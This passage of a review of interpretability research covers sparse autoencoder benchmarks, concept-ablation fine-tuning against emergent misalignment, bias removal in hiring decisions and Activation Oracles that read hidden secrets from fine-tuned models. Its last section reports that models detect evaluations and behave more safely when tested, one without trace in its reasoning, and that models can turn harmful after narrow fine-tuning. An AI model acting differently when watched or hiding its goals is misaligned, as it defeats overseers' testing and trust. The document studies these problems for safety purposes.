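### Which conclusions survive

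Without SCR and TPP, the Matryoshka SAE leads on three of six metrics. Its absorption result is the strongest of the three. Chanin did not audit that metric, and it covers only first letters, but the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is too large to be noise. The Matryoshka SAE also leads on RAVEL, whose main score did well in the audit. Its lead on sparse probing is weaker evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues say that this metric hardly distinguishes between SAE types. On the original one-latent version, two single runs must also differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be informative.

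Matryoshka SAEs have had mixed results on synthetic data. In SynthSAEBench, they recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction. In the synthetic test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they recovered only 7% to 9% of features when some were much more common than others, while TopK recovered 43%. The features in that test were independent of one another, so there was no hierarchy of general and specific concepts for the Matryoshka design to separate. Its advantage probably depends on how hierarchical a language model's concepts are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the design doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features.

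The claim that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well was based on the absorption, SCR and TPP metrics. The evidence now supports only a narrower claim, that larger dictionaries show more absorption, at least for first letters. Matryoshka training largely prevents this.

Even without SCR and TPP, the absorption results and SynthSAEBench support the finding that reconstruction is a poor guide to quality. In SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed better and recovered the features less well. The recommended L0 of 50 to 150 also still holds as a rule of thumb without SCR and TPP, because absorption and RAVEL scores are better at higher L0 and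 interpretability scores are better at lower L0.

### Simple methods that do as well or better

Even a reliable ranking of SAEs would not show whether any of them is worth using. Karvonen and colleagues concede that baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, but they kept those tasks so that the suite would cover a wide range of abilities. On RAVEL, for example, a method trained with labels scored 0.87, while an SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection scored 0.71 in Chanin's audit.

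Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied probing in more depth, using the 113 datasets that SAEBench later adopted. They tested whether adding classifiers built on SAE latents to a set of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, would improve performance. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured it on test data. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance.

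SAEs gave no meaningful average gain when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, logistic regression on the raw activations generalised better. The researchers had expected SAEs to help most in these harder conditions, because a classifier that starts from meaningful concepts should need less data.

These comparisons favour methods that learn from labels, but SAEs are attractive mainly because they might find concepts nobody has thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tried using latents to find flaws in datasets, such as wrong labels and misleading cues. This looked promising at first, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. The researchers do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

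SAEs fall short even in SynthSAEBench, where every feature is a direction by construction. Language models may not represent concepts as directions, which would prevent any SAE from recovering them fully, but this can't be the only reason SAEs fall short. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the true features, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression. Part of the gap may come from having only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately, since SAEs for real language models are also likely to have fewer latents than the model has features.

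Chanin cites two more negative results from 2025. *AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, found that SAEs were less effective for steering a model's output than either prompting or a vector made by subtracting one average activation from another. Karvonen had used this kind of vector to edit Chess-GPT's skill. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on a safety-related probing task and announced that it was deprioritizing SAE research.

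*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raises a different doubt, even about the metrics that did well in Chanin's audit, by comparing fully trained SAEs with baselines that have part of the network held at or near random values. One baseline fixes the latents' vectors, another fixes the weights that determine when latents activate, and a "soft-frozen" version lets each vector move only a limited distance from its random start. On real language models, the baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL.

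The soft-frozen SAEs are only partly random. Training can change each vector as long as it keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a vector can stay within this limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its starting point. The rest of the SAE can also learn to use that vector. When Chanin tested an SAE with fully random weights, the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. So these metrics can distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, but a high score doesn't show that the SAE has found the directions the model uses.

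## Removing unwanted concepts and describing activations in words

SAEBench left open whether interpretability tools can solve a problem that developers face in practice. One candidate is that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, sometimes teaches it more than developers intended. For example, models fine-tuned to write code with security holes can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as advising users to hurt themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

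Developers who notice the problem can add training data with better answers. But a model might behave well in every test and badly after release, and then nobody has examples of the bad behaviour to train against.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang led a 2025 project on this problem, with Karvonen as a co-author. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes their method, CAFT, which stops the model from using certain concepts while it trains, without changing the training data.

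### How CAFT works

1. Collect activations on the training data, or on a fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts. The method needs no examples of the unwanted behaviour.
2. Find candidate directions. One option is principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the differences between activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and finds the directions along which they vary most. The other is to use an SAE's latents.
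3. Read the texts that score highest on each direction and select the directions that stand for unwanted concepts. For insecure code, some of these were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.
4. Fine-tune the model while projecting the selected directions out of its activations.
5. Use the finished model as normal, without the projection.

The projection in step 4 replaces each activation x with

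x − VVᵀx

where the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unwanted directions. Take an activation with only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and a single unwanted direction, v = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of x along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The activation (5, 5) has 7 units along v, and it also ends up at (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only along v, so a layer that reads the projected version can't tell them apart.

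The projection also removes the same component from the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. Training therefore doesn't adjust earlier layers to write the concept into the activation at that point, and later layers can't learn to use it.

### What CAFT changed

The team trained two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, to write insecure code. They summarise the result as a tenfold cut in misalignment. With directions from PCA, which worked better than SAE latents here, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen and 6 in Mistral. Both models could still write insecure code.

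A method that only slowed learning might also reduce misalignment, so the team compared CAFT with ordinary training on fewer insecure examples. At the same score for writing vulnerable code, the CAFT models were much less misaligned, so any loss of performance on the coding task doesn't explain the improvement. Directions that the researchers chose by reading examples also worked better than random directions or the top-ranked ones, so the interpretation step helped.

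The other two tasks were multiple-choice problems with a misleading cue in every training example. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fitted grammatically, but the training data also linked gender to profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on topics such as sport and sentiment, with two sets of answers, and the model had to learn to ignore one question. More such data wouldn't have helped, because the cue always matched the right answer.

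When the team then reversed the cue, ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most pairs of question topics. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE latents gave better results than PCA. This counts in favour of SAEs, although the team compared them with PCA and not with the label-trained methods that beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

CAFT failed on a pair of grammatical topics, subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers struggled to find directions that separated them. The method depends heavily on someone finding the right directions, which takes a lot of manual reading. Automated descriptions reduced this work but were not as good as human judgement.

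Even a well-chosen projection may not fully remove a concept if the model finds another way to represent it. CAFT also rules out certain concepts without specifying what the model should learn instead, so the model may settle on a different bad solution that nobody anticipated. Casademunt, Juang and their co-authors concede that for emergent misalignment, training on examples of good behaviour would probably work better. They propose CAFT for cases where such examples aren't available.

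### Removing a direction or adding it

When the team posted the work on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the *Persona Vectors* paper does almost the opposite and gets a similar result. Its method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction to the activations only during training. The model can then fit the insecure code without learning to produce the misaligned direction itself.

Another commenter, following an appendix to that paper, suggested that CAFT might sometimes accidentally be preventative steering, because zero is an arbitrary value in the residual stream. For example, if a model's activations average −3 along a misaligned direction, setting that component to zero pushes them 3 units *towards* misalignment.

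The CAFT team tested this by separating the projection's effect on activations from its effect on gradients. Changing the activations while letting the gradients through worked nearly as well as full CAFT in one of the two code models, but didn't reduce misalignment at all in the other. In that second model, blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit.

They also tried adding or subtracting a constant vector during training, based on the average component that the projection removes. Subtracting it worked in the model where changing the activations had been enough, as one would expect if CAFT had been steering that model towards misalignment. In the other model, adding it worked. In both models, the vector had to be about three to five times the average to come close to CAFT's full effect. CAFT therefore seems to have succeeded for different reasons in the two models, and the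 team says it doesn't know what determines which effect dominates.

Preventative steering may suit emergent misalignment, because a model that already has a misaligned persona can easily use that persona to fit the insecure code. It can also work with a vector that ordinary fine-tuning would never have strengthened, whereas blocking gradients helps only along directions that training would otherwise change. Ablation probably makes more sense for misleading cues such as gender, which developers want the model to ignore whatever its value.

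### Hiring decisions and unwanted code

The choice of zero had a more visible effect in a study of hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés, varied the details that signal race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. Without company details in the prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was about two percentage points or less in four open models. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture increased Mistral Small's gap to 11 points. The largest gap in any model was 12 points, and wherever the added context produced bias, the bias favoured Black and female candidates.

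The models' written reasoning didn't reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender as a factor. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no such mentions in three other sets of biased decisions either.

To reduce the bias in the open models, Karvonen and Marks computed a direction u for each attribute from the difference between two groups' average activations on a separate, synthetic dataset. They then changed each activation v to

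v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. With b = 0 this is the projection that CAFT uses, but in early trials zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint, the gaps were typically under one point and always under 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, even though its directions came from texts with explicit signals or names. This is good evidence that the directions capture more than particular words. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so its results are weaker evidence about real hiring systems.

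An earlier case study, *Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024), had reported a practical success for SAEs. The start-up Benchify wanted a model to write software tests without regular expressions, a compact notation for matching text, and better prompts hadn't solved the problem. Steering with SAE latents worked better than the alternatives tested, including directions learned from labelled examples. The company Tilde co-wrote the study, and Benchify had not put the method into production. One reader suggested it would be simpler to check the output every 100 tokens or so, rewind if a regular expression appeared, and insert a comment forbidding it.

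### Activation Oracles

All of these methods require a person to find directions and work out what they mean. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to do the interpreting. An Activation Oracle takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer. The work builds on LatentQA, in which Pan and colleagues trained models to answer such questions in narrower settings.

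The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one under study. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder characters and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a consistent strength.

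Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions in a conversation, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets. In the largest group, about 600,000 examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that the activations came from. This task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B.

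The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles were trained on activations from the original models only. In the table, "internal methods" are earlier techniques that use activations rather than prompting alone.

| Test | What the oracle had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% correct, against 4% for the best internal method |
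| User gender | The user's gender, which the model acts on but denies knowing | Better than the internal methods |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction that the model follows but won't reveal | 59% correct, against 52% for the best internal method; prompting did better |
| Emergent misalignment | What fine-tuning had changed, such as teaching risky financial advice | 2 out of 5, level with the best internal method |

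The oracles were best or tied for best on three of the four tests. On the last test, a score of 2 out of 5 means identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, even without detecting a problem with the model. The oracles were easier to apply than the competing methods, which needed tuning or several steps for each task.

An oracle might do well by reconstructing the target model's input text from its activations and using that text to answer, a problem known as text inversion. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained versions. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Some of the information must therefore have come from the activations, but most answers were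 wrong.

Anthropic, where several of the co-authors are based, raises another difficulty in a summary of the work, which is that a capable oracle could draw its own conclusion and report it as the target model's belief. For example, the target may have picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and the oracle could make that inference itself. A linear probe is less likely to do this because it can only take a weighted sum. Unlike SAEs, oracles also answer only the questions people ask.

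### Vague answers and a better oracle

Other researchers tried the released oracles on safety tasks in early 2026 and found them hard to use. Many answers were too vague to be wrong, and others contained invented details. One test used fragments of reasoning such as "No, because it's a", which a model had written both for complete maths problems and for problems missing a necessary fact. The words were the same, so only the activations could reveal the difference. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases.

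In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, mentored by Karvonen and Nanda, tried to fix these faults. They defend the original oracles on one point, noting that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "no" whatever the question, which hides what they can detect. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was only 50% accurate. But when Bauer and colleagues ranked cases by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", a sycophantic case came above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. The tendency to answer "no" can't fully explain the oracles' poor results, because the critics used the same ranking measure on their own sycophancy test and got at most 60%.

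Bauer and colleagues made four changes to the training:

- They replaced the LatentQA questions. A language model split another model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first, but plausibly answerable from its activations.
- They took the text for the token-prediction task from the target model's own reasoning instead of from web pages.
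- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, a little past the middle of the network.
- They doubled the strength of the injected activations.

Together these changes raised the score on AObench, a new set of tests for oracles, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions made the largest difference. At first they led the oracle to invent more details, because it was making more specific claims that could be wrong. Doubling the injection strength barely changed the overall score but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. The score for being specific rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

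Bauer and colleagues describe the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use. They also found a simple way to filter out guesses, which is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight responses agree. On Taboo, this kept 19.4% of the answers, and 94.3% of those were correct, compared with 46.6% without the filter. They note that for many other purposes, reading the target model's written reasoning gives the same insight.

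They expect a newer method, natural language autoencoders, to be a better basis for training oracles. These autoencoders learn to turn an activation into text that a second model can use to reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in 2026 and used the LatentQA questions to train an autoencoder for conversation. Bauer and colleagues think a better set of questions would improve it substantially.

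### What testing behaviour can show

Karvonen has argued that looking inside models will matter more as they improve, because behavioural tests will reveal less. Developers control everything a model receives as input, and they can save its state, replay a conversation or invent a scenario. A sufficiently intelligent model could work this out and treat every interaction, even a real one, as a possible test. More realistic tests wouldn't remove the suspicion, since it doesn't depend on any flaw in the scenario.

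Current models recognise many tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research described a rise in this awareness from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. When researchers suppressed it, covert harmful behaviour increased, so the tests had made the models look safer than they were. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign in its written reasoning. Researchers found this only by examining the model's internals.

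In these cases, models recognize particular tests, which is less than we would expect from Karvonen's argument. There is some evidence of broader suspicion. Asked whether models mistake real use for testing, one researcher reported that some tend to assume they are being evaluated even in real use, but don't hold the belief firmly. A model that always believed it was being tested could behave equally well in tests and in real use, so the tests would still be informative. The danger is a model that suspects it is being tested during tests but not when the stakes are real.

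In another reply to Karvonen, a commenter argues that if models become permanently wary, tests will reveal little about how they behave on average. A tester could still prove that a model is capable of doing something terrible by finding one input that makes it do so, though wariness might make such failures harder to find by reducing them from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Testing has never been able to show that no such input exists, and the commenter suggests relying on control measures that limit the damage a model could do.

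*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point formally. If a model can tell when it is being evaluated, no finite set of behavioural tests can establish that it is aligned, because a misaligned model could pass them all. The tests still rule out every kind of model that would have failed them.

Evidence from inside a model may not convince anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that convincing evidence of misalignment must rest at least partly on what the model does. Malign reasoning found by reading a model's internals could be enough if it also predicted the model's behaviour. Activation Oracles are far from meeting that standard while they still invent details, and a model that is careful in every test would give researchers few chances to check the oracles' answers.
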